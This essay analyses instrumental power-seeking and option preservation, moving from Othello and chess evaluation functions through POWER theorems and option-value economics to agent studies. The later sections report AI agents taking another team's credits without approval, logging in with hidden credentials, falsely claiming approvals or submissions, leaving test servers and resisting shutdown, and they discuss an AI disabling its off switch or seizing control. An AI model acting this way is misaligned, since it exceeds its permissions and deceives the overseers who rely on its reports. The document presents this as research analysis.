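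Iago's weights also rose during the game. Norvig's (1991) approximation of its evaluation function, in *othello2.lisp*, gives current mobility a weight of 52,000 at the first move, 100,000 at move 25 and 121,000 at move 46. The weight on the edges of the board grows too, and the mobility weight is largest relative to it at about move 25. The program multiplies the mobility weight by the player's lead in available moves, divided by two plus the total number of moves available to both players. A lead of 15 moves to 12 gives 3/29 (about 0.10), and a lead of 4 to 1 gives 3/7 (about 0.43). The same three-move lead therefore counts about four times as much when moves are scarce, as they usually are late in the game.

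So Othello programs give mobility more and more weight until they can search to the end of the game, and then drop it abruptly. *CS 221 Othello Report* (Do, Chong and colleagues, 2002) describes a program for a larger board with 92 squares. When 14 or fewer are empty, it scores positions only by the difference in discs. The weights for earlier stages were trained backwards from the end. The last of these stages were fitted to predict the difference in discs, and each earlier stage was fitted to match a four-ply search that used the weights already found for later stages. The program therefore gave early mobility weight only for what it led to later in the game.

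In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), the evaluation function for a version of Othello gives 5 points for each extra available move and about 10,000 for a win. A lead of ten available moves is therefore worth 50 points during the game, but it doesn't affect the score once the game is over.

The end of a game also affects which options are worth having. *Comparison Training for Computer Chinese Chess* (2018) describes a common method that gives each feature of a position one weight for the opening and another for the endgame, and shifts gradually from the first to the second as pieces leave the board. Experts in Chinese chess rate cannons above knights in the opening but below them in the endgame. A cannon captures by jumping over another piece, so it has fewer targets when few pieces are left.

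### Turning an advantage into a win

Chess players who are well ahead usually simplify the position by exchanging pieces. A player who is a rook up, for example, will often offer to exchange queens. A queen in the centre of an open board has 27 moves, so both players give up many options. But the exchange also takes away the opponent's best chance of a surprise attack or a draw by endless checks. A narrow win counts as much as a crushing one, so the leader has little use for the options a queen provides and good reason to fear the opponent's queen.

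Slater's measure of mobility can hide this sacrifice. Suppose White has 40 moves and Black has 32, and an exchange removes 20 from each. White's lead is still eight moves, but as a share of both players' moves it rises from 0.11 to 0.25. White's mobility has improved by this measure, although White has half as many moves as before. Statistics that link such a lead to winning therefore don't show that winners keep many options open.

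Iago made a similar sacrifice in its 1981 game against The Moor. Three of its moves let The Moor take corners, which are usually the best squares on the board. Iago could do this safely because The Moor had so few good moves left, and Iago still won easily. It used its lead in mobility to win the game rather than preserving that lead for its own sake.

The player who is behind should instead avoid exchanges, since the opponent has fewer chances to make a mistake in a simple position. So how much a chess player values open options depends partly on who is winning, and a player who is sure of the highest possible payoff has no further use for them.

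### Patience in the power-seeking theorems

POWER, the measure that Turner and colleagues use, depends on the discount rate γ. When γ is close to 0, only the next state matters. If the agent can choose among k next states whose rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, its POWER is the average reward of the best one, k/(k + 1). This depends only on how many different states the agent can reach in one move, so mobility resembles POWER for an agent that gives almost no weight to later rewards.

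The example with two rooms shows what such an agent misses. From the starting state in either room, the agent can stay where it is or move to one other state. An impatient agent therefore has a POWER of 2/3 in both. But in the left-hand room it can't stay in the second state and has to go back after each visit. Its POWER there is

(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ),

which falls to 0.61 when γ is 0.5 and to 7/12, or 0.58, as γ approaches 1. In the right-hand room it remains 2/3. The two rooms offer the same number of moves, and only an agent that looks further ahead has a reason to prefer one of them.

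How widely the theorems apply also depends on the agent's patience. The results that hold for every γ require one set of options to contain a relabelled copy of another, including the timing of each visit. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments meet this condition. If the larger set lies at the end of a longer corridor, no relabelling makes the timing match. Their broader results assume that the agent cares only about its average reward over unlimited time, so no finite delay matters.

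Discounting can make an agent prefer the branch with fewer options if the other branch takes longer to pay off. Suppose one branch leads straight to a single place, and the other leads to three places after a delay of d steps without reward. The agent knows all the rewards, which are again independent and uniform. It takes the branch with three places with probability 0.75γᵈ. Without discounting this is 75%, which matches the earlier formula n/(n + m). With γ at 0.9, a delay of three steps lowers it to 55%. At four steps it is 49%, and from there on most agents prefer the branch with one place.

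Turner and colleagues warn that agents would generally resist deactivation if they could, but the warning is about agents that maximise average reward in this way. They prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER in the limit also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave open whether an action that is optimal more often in the limit is also optimal more often when γ is close enough to 1. They also suggest that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but this is a conjecture.

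### Tasks with a deadline

Many AI tasks are short. Suppose an agent must convert twenty files by this evening, and could spend 30 minutes getting access to a second machine that would save five minutes per file. Getting access saves time overall only if more than six files remain. After the last file, the access is useless for this task.

Whether the agent then gives up the access depends on its goal. A deadline limits an agent's interest in future options only if its goal ends with the task. An agent whose goal was to convert as many files as possible over its lifetime would keep the access for later jobs, even though each job was short. The length of the task is therefore not enough to predict how the agent will behave.

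In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that an agent might never stop even if its goal is limited, such as making exactly a million paperclips. It could not be completely certain that it had succeeded, so it could always use more resources to check. The argument would also apply to an agent that has to deliver one parcel, even though it seems to have nothing left to do after the delivery.

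This argument assumes that checking uses up nothing the agent cares about. Suppose success is worth 1, the agent is 99% sure of it, and another round of checks and repairs would raise the chance to 99.9% but carry a penalty of 0.01. The agent would gain 0.009 and lose 0.01, so it should stop. A modest penalty for time or computing power is then enough to make the agent stop after finishing a task, as it would when a game ends. The penalty has to count in the agent's own goal, since a charge to its owner would not change its decision.

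### Moves that cannot be taken back

A chess player can often return a knight to its previous square, but can never undo a capture or a pawn move. A game has at most 30 captures, because the kings stay on the board, and at most 96 pawn moves, because each of the 16 pawns can advance at most six times. In Othello every move is permanent, since it fills a square that never becomes empty again.

For patient agents, permanent changes matter much more than temporary ones. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, that is at most 0.01. Such an agent loses almost nothing by going to the wrong state, because it can go back.

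A move can do lasting harm even if the rules allow the player to reverse it. In chess, a knight can often return to the square it left, but the opponent moves first and may attack that square or use the turn elsewhere on the board. Similarly, an AI agent may be able to restore a file it deleted, but only after someone has missed a deadline because the file was gone.

### What restarts teach

A lost rook stays lost for the rest of the game, but at worst the player loses that game. A program can then start a new game and keep what it has learned. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It could lose many of those games and still become much stronger.

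Some of these losses are necessary. Buro argued that his Othello statistics could give a reasonable weight to holding corners only because one side sometimes fell into a trap and lost a corner. Do and colleagues deliberately added mistakes to the practice games they generated. Their program was ten times as likely to choose each move as the next best one, so about one move in ten was not its first choice.

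The number of restarts also changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose a player has an opening that wins 60% of games. An untried opening wins either 80% or 20%, with equal chance, and ten games are enough to find out which. During the trial, the player wins one fewer game on average than with the known opening. If the new opening is good, the player gains 0.2 wins in each later game, so before the trial the expected gain is 0.1 wins per later game. The trial is worthwhile if the player has more than ten games to play after it. A player with only one game has a better chance of winning with the opening they know.

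An agent with a single attempt cannot learn from its own fatal mistake. Suppose a habit leads to disaster in 1% of games. A program that plays a thousand games loses about ten of them this way and can learn to avoid the habit. An agent that repeats the habit a thousand times in one life, with the same risk each time and any disaster final, has about one chance in 23,000 of surviving. It has to learn of the danger from simulations, other agents' mistakes or its own reasoning.

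Restarts also reveal options that an agent did not know it had. Turner and colleagues discuss an agent that can go left or right. If it goes left, half of its actions lead to one place and half to another. If it goes right, one action leads to a third place, one to a fourth and all the others to a fifth. There are so many actions that an agent trying them at random will almost never find the third or fourth place. As far as it can tell, the left offers two destinations and the right only one. With uniform rewards and unlimited patience, its usable POWER is 2/3 on the left and 1/2 on the right. An agent that knew every action would have 3/4 on the right, so learning the actions gives the right more usable POWER than the left.

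If there were only a thousand actions, an agent that could restart would find both hidden places within a thousand tries, but with one random try it would have a 0.2% chance of finding either. What the agent knows therefore affects which choice it thinks keeps more options open, and an observer who counts all the options may predict the wrong choice.

Developers can also train AI agents in simulated environments that they reset after each task. This gives the agents some of the same advantages as game programs, but it can teach them to disregard permanent harm. If a training task rewards only a finished report, an agent that deletes someone's files to free up space loses no reward, and the files are restored for the next task. The agent has no reason to learn that such losses last unless the developers penalize them. This kind of training also doesn't directly reward gaining access that would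 be useful after the reset. It could still reward gaining access early in a long task, and an agent might carry that habit into settings that are never reset.

### The value of waiting

An agent that can't start again may still be able to wait for information. Suppose a commitment will either gain 60 or lose 40, with equal chance, so committing now is worth 10 on average. If the agent waits, it will learn which case it is in and can commit only in the good one. Waiting subtracts 5 in either case, so it is worth 30 − 5 = 25 on average. The option value is the difference, 15.

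In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied this reasoning to the development of natural areas. They showed that even a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk should count the loss of later choices against development. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) showed that planners who replace uncertain payoffs with their averages will choose the irreversible course too often. In the example, such a planner would compare the average gain of 10 with the zero from doing nothing, and commit.

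Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended the idea to business investment in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They liken an opportunity to invest to a financial option, which gives its owner the right but not the obligation to buy something later. A firm that invests uses up this option, so the option's value is one of the costs of investing. In the example, committing now brings in 10 but gives up an opportunity worth 25.

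Waiting has this advantage only because the agent can't undo the commitment without a large loss. If it could back out of the bad case and lose 10 instead of 40, committing at once would be worth 25, the same as waiting. The size of the possible gain doesn't affect the advantage. If the good case were worth 100 instead of 60, committing would be worth 30 and waiting 45, still 15 more. Waiting helps only by avoiding the loss, which Ben Bernanke called the "bad news principle" in 1983.

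The size of the gain does matter if a rival may take the opportunity while the agent waits. If the chance of this is p, waiting is worth

30(1 − p) − 5,

which is more than 10 only while p is below one half. If the good case paid 100, the agent should wait only while p is below 30%, because it would have more to lose by being late. A rival can therefore turn the same irreversible choice from a reason for patience into a reason for haste.

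Chess players also make quiet moves to see what the opponent will do. But the opponent chooses a reply to hurt them, while the news in Arrow and Fisher's model isn't chosen to help or hurt anyone. A chess player therefore can't count on the opponent's reply being useful, as an agent can with such news.

### When learning favours less flexibility

The economist Larry Epstein showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) that expecting to learn more is not always a reason to keep more options open. Let V(x, b) be the best payoff an agent can expect later if it holds back an amount x now and then forms beliefs b. The effect of better information depends on the slope of V with respect to x, which is the extra value of holding back slightly more.

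Better information makes the agent's later beliefs more varied, because the agent will become more confident in one direction or another. If the slope is a convex function of b, this variation raises the average slope, and the agent should hold back at least as much as before. If the slope is concave, the agent should hold back no more than before. If it is neither, better information can mean that the agent should hold back more or less.

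Learning can reduce the need for flexibility. For example, a farmer with a store of grain needs 8 sacks next year and can plant two crops. One will return two sacks for every sack planted and the other will return nothing, but the farmer doesn't know which is which. To be safe, the farmer must save 8 sacks and plant 4 of each crop. If a forecast will identify the good crop before planting, the farmer needs to save only 4 sacks and can eat the other 4 now. Eating them is irreversible, but the farmer does it because the forecast is coming.

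In the commitment example, the agent either keeps the whole choice or loses it, and keeping it has no other effect on later payoffs, so the prospect of learning can only favour waiting. Spare money, computing time and grain are different, because an agent that learns to use them better may need less of them. An AI system whose goal requires only a certain amount could therefore have a reason to gather fewer resources if it expects to become better informed.

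### Securing one option by closing another

Irreversibility favours caution when the agent's own move would close its options. When someone else might close them, it can favour acting first, so an agent that wants only to keep a choice open can have a reason to take a choice away from someone else. Suppose the agent in the commitment example faces a 40% chance that a rival will take the opportunity, so waiting is worth 13. It can instead give up 8 to shut the rival out permanently and then wait safely, which is worth 25 − 8 = 17. Shutting the rival out is the better choice whenever the chance of losing the opportunity is above 8/30, or about 27%.

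Unlike a threat, this works even if the rival doesn't see the move or believe anything about it. Thorstad considers a similar argument about AI, in which an agent takes resources partly so that people can't use them to close off its options. He replies in part with Gallow's point that disempowering people could itself close off options.

This reply applies Arrow and Fisher's reasoning to shutting someone out, which is also irreversible. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the agent will later find it needs the rival's help for something worth 40. That possibility lowers the expected value of shutting the rival out by 10, from 17 to 7. The agent does better to leave the rival alone and wait, even with a 40% chance of losing the opportunity.

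A temporary guarantee can be better than either course. If the rival would agree to stay away until the news arrives for a payment of 6, waiting would be worth 19 and the agent could still ask for help afterwards. The appeal of permanently removing another party's options therefore depends on what agreements are available and whether the agent can rely on them. An AI system that could trust people not to interrupt it before a certain date would have less reason to disable its off switch than one that expected an interruption at any moment.

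Chess doesn't allow such agreements. A player who fears a rook can capture it, block it or avoid it, but can't pay the opponent to leave it where it is for ten moves. And except in rare cases such as stalemate, a player who captures a rook will never wish that the opponent still had it.

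## Evidence from AI agents outside board games

AI agents now work with files, budgets and websites, so researchers can look for option preservation directly instead of inferring it from games. They have mostly found agents taking shortcuts to an assigned goal, like the language models that tampered with a chess program. A good test must distinguish these shortcuts from option preservation.

### What a direct test would need

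Suppose an agent on a company's computers receives one of 50 unrelated assignments, such as translating a manual or repairing a database. Before starting, it can get access to a second machine, which takes three minutes. Access shortens 30 of the assignments by eight minutes and makes no difference to the other 20. Only the assignment changes from run to run. The three minutes matter because an agent might get access for no reason if doing so took no time.

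If the agent knows its assignment and wants to finish quickly, it should get access 60% of the time. That would be some evidence of convergence, since 30 different goals would lead to the same means. If the agent will learn its assignment only later, it should always get access, because it can expect to save 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 minutes. The rise from 60% to 100% would show option preservation, because the agent would be making an effort to get access it might not need.

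An agent that merely follows instructions would get access only when told to. An agent that imitates stories about power-hungry machines would respond to names. To test for this, the researchers could call the useful access "spare room 4" and offer a useless "master key" beside it. The imitator would choose the key, while an agent that plans ahead would choose the spare room.

None of the studies below meets this whole standard, but some meet parts of it.

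### Stories and written answers

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Alexander Pan and colleagues released in 2023, was an early attempt to measure power-seeking outside board games. An agent plays text adventures by choosing among written continuations, and labels on the scenes mark harmful acts and gains in power. Pan and colleagues reported some tension between scoring points and behaving ethically. But a story's writer decides which choices succeed, and a writer who likes intrigue will reward characters who gain power. Each story also has its own goals, so the goal and the environment change together. And a language model might pick the ruthless continuation only because it is typical of the genre.

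In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues tested language models for instrumental goals in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks about behaviour such as hacking, self-copying and strategically appearing aligned. They use another model to judge whether each answer contains such reasoning.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave these tasks to 16 successive versions of an open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. The model gave instrumental answers 25.0% of the time after training on example answers, and 38.2% of the time after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Its developers then trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on problems whose solutions a program can check. The rate reached 46.1% at step 200 of this stage, but fell to 11.8% by the end.

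The rate of instrumental answers fell between the earliest and the final version, whereas it should have kept rising if practice at reaching goals steadily strengthened instrumental reasoning. Thirteen answers changed from instrumental to not instrumental, and three changed the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%.

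The peak at step 200 is less certain. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers there, and two judges tossing coins would agree on half. The fall after it may also be due to the limit on answer length. Alparslan and colleagues stopped each answer at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), and reinforcement learning often makes models reason at greater length, so some later answers may have been cut off before the model got to its plan.

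Alparslan and colleagues warn that the result is specific to this model family and benchmark, and that an instrumental answer does not show that the model has a corresponding goal. The model only writes text, so it loses nothing by describing a plan to gather power. It may also be repeating what people have written about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that such writing in the training data affects how well aligned a model is, and that later training weakens this effect but does not remove it.

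### Agents with a shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) came closer to a direct test by letting agents act. It gave ten models seven office-like tasks on simulated computers. In one, a team is running out of credits for cloud services. The agent can scale down the services and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval. Each model tried eight variants of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

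The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. The counts for each variant in the table are calculated from the total and the differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Variant | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
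| The same, with success called critical | 4 |
| The same, with success called critical in existential terms | 3 |
| Vague rules, official route open | 14 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The overall rate of 5.1% combines different situations. In 18 of the 86 cases, the rules permitted the shortcut. Where the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route worked, the agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or 2%. Where the shortcut was the only way to finish, they took it in nearly 18% of runs.

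Cases fell from 17 to one when a permitted shortcut stopped being useful, which is good evidence that usefulness affects what agents do. This also meets one part of the standard, because an agent attracted to access for its own sake would have taken the useless shortcut too. But each task had a single goal, so the study cannot show that agents with different goals converge on the same means, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge.

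The order of events is also evidence against option preservation. A review of the records confirmed 83 cases in which the agent took a shortcut towards its task, and in 74 of them it had tried the official route first. An agent that acquired access to keep in reserve would have done so before running into trouble.

Only 11 of the 1,680 runs contained a clear sign that the agent treated its situation as a test, although a model may do this without writing it down. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that ambiguous instructions may explain much of the resistance to shutdown that other researchers have reported.

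### When seeking power is worth it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out three groups of conditions under which an AI would seek power in ways its developers didn't intend. The AI has to make plans, carry them out and consider plans that involve seeking power. It has to care about results far enough in the future that it has time to gain power and use it. Seeking power also has to be its best option, given everything else it cares about. Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that roughly meet the first two groups of conditions, because a useful assistant has to plan and pursue results. He finds it much less clear that AI systems will meet the third, even if they are superintelligent.

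Whether an agent meets the third condition depends on how much it values the power it would gain (G), how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it (D), how bad a failed attempt would be (F) and how good its best alternative is (A). If the attempt would succeed with probability p, a simple version of the condition is

p(G − D) − (1 − p)F > A.

Suppose G is 100, D is 20, F is 50 and A is 10. The agent should seek power if its chance of success is above 46%. If its ordinary work is worth 40 instead of 10, the chance must be above 69%. An argument that power is useful for nearly every goal shows only that G is positive for nearly every agent.

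The condition is much easier to meet if the agent could take control easily and in many ways. Failure is then so unlikely that F hardly matters, and the agent can probably find a route it doesn't mind taking. Even a slight preference for having control would be enough. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument about AI takeover is about a system in this position, which is close to Tarsney's exception for near-absolute power.

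The formula also fits the results from the office tasks. Blocking the official route lowered A, because the alternative was now an unfinished task, and the agents took the shortcut more often. Calling success critical made no difference, as the formula would predict, because an agent could succeed either way while the official route was open, so higher stakes made both options more valuable. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did not test critical stakes with the official route blocked, when the stakes should matter.

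In a repeat of the blocked variant with the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy reduced this to four, and so did an approved way to report that the task was blocked. The reminder presumably raised D, and the reporting route raised A. Carlsmith recommends combining both kinds of change, as societies do when they both make crime difficult and teach children that it is wrong.

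### Measuring an agent's control

Researchers can also measure how much control an agent has without waiting for it to break a rule. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) did this in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* with a form of empowerment, the quantity that the assistants in Yang and colleagues' gridworlds maximised. Empowerment is how many bits of information an agent's action gives about its later situation. An agent that is equally likely to take either of two doors has one bit of empowerment if the doors lead to different rooms, and zero if they lead to the same room.

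This version of the measure depends on what the agent actually does. An agent that always takes the left door has an empowerment of zero, even though it could have gone right, because an observer who knows its habits learns nothing from its choice. A high score shows that the agent does different things with different effects. Mobility also counts moves that the player never makes, so the same agent can have high mobility and zero empowerment.

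Song and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate empowerment from records of agents' actions. On simulated websites, estimated empowerment rose with the agents' success in three of four domains, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. There was no such relationship in the shopping domain, perhaps because reasoning about prices was harder for the agents than navigating the site. Across all four domains, the correlation was 0.39.

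Some high scores came from behaviour that did not help with the task. A version of the open model Qwen2.5 scored well on the Reddit-based domain but did its tasks badly, because in 40% of its runs it left the test server for real websites. In a customer service test that every model mostly failed, smaller models scored higher than larger ones. The smaller models invented invalid commands, and the resulting error messages were varied enough to look like control.

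Song and colleagues also removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site. GPT-4o found the username and password on a hidden page and logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Entering a valid login had an estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for an invalid one. The estimate can be negative even though true empowerment can't. The measure could therefore help people notice when an agent gains access it shouldn't have.

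But the agent in this case had to log in to do its assigned task. In a test of option preservation, the login would be available during tasks that don't require it, and using it would take up a few of the agent's steps.

### Groups of agents with a common task

*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, published by Anthropic in 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks, ten for a consultancy and two for a software team. Each task had a business goal that conflicted with an ethical one, and the researchers scored both from 0 to 1. In all 12 tasks, the teams did better on the business goal and worse on the ethical one.

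In one task, a bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers, calling this predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. A team of agents running the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans with automatic refinancing. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

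Since the model was the same, the difference came from how the agents worked together. Agents with narrow roles, such as making financial projections, did their own part without considering the whole problem. Some ignored emails from agents who raised ethical concerns, or left those agents out of later conversations. Thorstad's bank example involved someone who weighs money against other values, but in a team that may be nobody's job. The team can then act more like a chess program, which has a single goal, than any member would alone.

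Shen and colleagues did not measure whether the teams gathered access or influence, so the study is evidence about single-minded pursuit of a task, not about keeping options open. The effect also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 4.5 showed a much smaller difference in ethics between teams and single agents on the consulting tasks.

### The sceptics' reading

Sceptics can accept all these results and still deny that the agents were seeking power. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that much present misbehaviour comes from AIs trying to appear successful, driven by a mixture of motives that happened to perform well in training, rather than from coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage. This explanation is not meant to be reassuring, since the piece still describes current AIs as seeming misaligned.

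Some of the office tasks fit this reading well. Agents said that the finance department had approved an unauthorised transfer of credits, and that they had submitted an analysis when the official submission had not succeeded. False claims like these make an agent look successful but don't give it new options. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

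This reading also explains why the agents usually tried the official route first. An agent that is trying to finish its task has no use for another team's credits until it runs short of its own. But this explanation applies only to habits that current training has produced. Different training could produce a habit of gathering options even in a system that never reasons about power.

### How habits spread in training

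Reinforcement learning makes a behaviour more common when it earns more reward than the alternatives. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this with an equation based on population genetics. Let π be the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and let g be its advantage in reward, measured in standard deviations. If L is the log-odds, ln(π/(1 − π)), then

dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π),

where κη is a constant that depends on the training method. A rare behaviour spreads slowly at first because training seldom has a chance to reward it. With the same advantage, a behaviour that starts at 1% takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%.

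In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more common in training. They report that it held in tests on different training pipelines.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a toy model of such pressures, hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Variety might favour any strategy that works across environments, because the model can practise it in all of them. Suppose developers run 1,000 practice attempts. If all of them are in one environment, a trick that works only there can get up to 1,000 attempts of practice, the same as a general strategy. If the developers spread the attempts evenly over 100 environments, each local trick gets at most ten, but the general strategy can still get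 1,000, provided that practice in one environment improves it in the others.

In the toy model, a general strategy can win in a single environment only if it has a head start in skill or improves faster. With more environments, it can win from a weaker start, and the rarer it is at first, the more varied the training has to be. The post is mainly about reward-seeking but says the same reasoning could apply to instrumental power-seeking. It also warns against taking the model's details seriously. For example, the model assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help an agent that is thinking about reward.

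A program that trains only on chess can learn to value open lines and active knights, which are useless in Othello, without learning anything about options in general. A system that trains on thousands of different tasks might do better with one general habit, such as getting more access than it needs at the start. This is a possible way to learn option preservation that board games don't offer. It is also closer to Bostrom's thesis than the chess results are, because the tasks have many different goals.

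Training should reinforce a habit of getting extra access only if the habit raises the reward on average. Suppose getting extra access adds 0.1 to the reward in 30 of 100 environments, but wastes time in the other 70 and lowers the reward there by 0.05. The average effect is (3 − 3.5)/100, or −0.005, so training should make indiscriminate access-seeking rarer. An agent that got extra access only when the task called for it would earn more reward, but that is ordinary planning. Varied training would also favour a general habit of asking permission, if developers consistently penalised agents for taking access without it.

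So far, the evidence about such general strategies concerns reward-seeking and is mixed. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of an OpenAI model sided more with whatever they believed their grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, the model family that Alparslan and colleagues studied, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3's less varied training may be the reason, but the two models differ in many other ways.

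To test whether varied training produces a general habit of keeping options open, researchers could train one copy of a model on a single kind of task and another on a hundred kinds, using the same amount of computing power for each. They could give both copies the 50 assignments from the earlier example and offer them access to the second machine. If varied training does produce the habit, the copy trained on a hundred kinds of task should spend the three minutes more often, even on some of the 20 assignments where it already has the information that access won't help.
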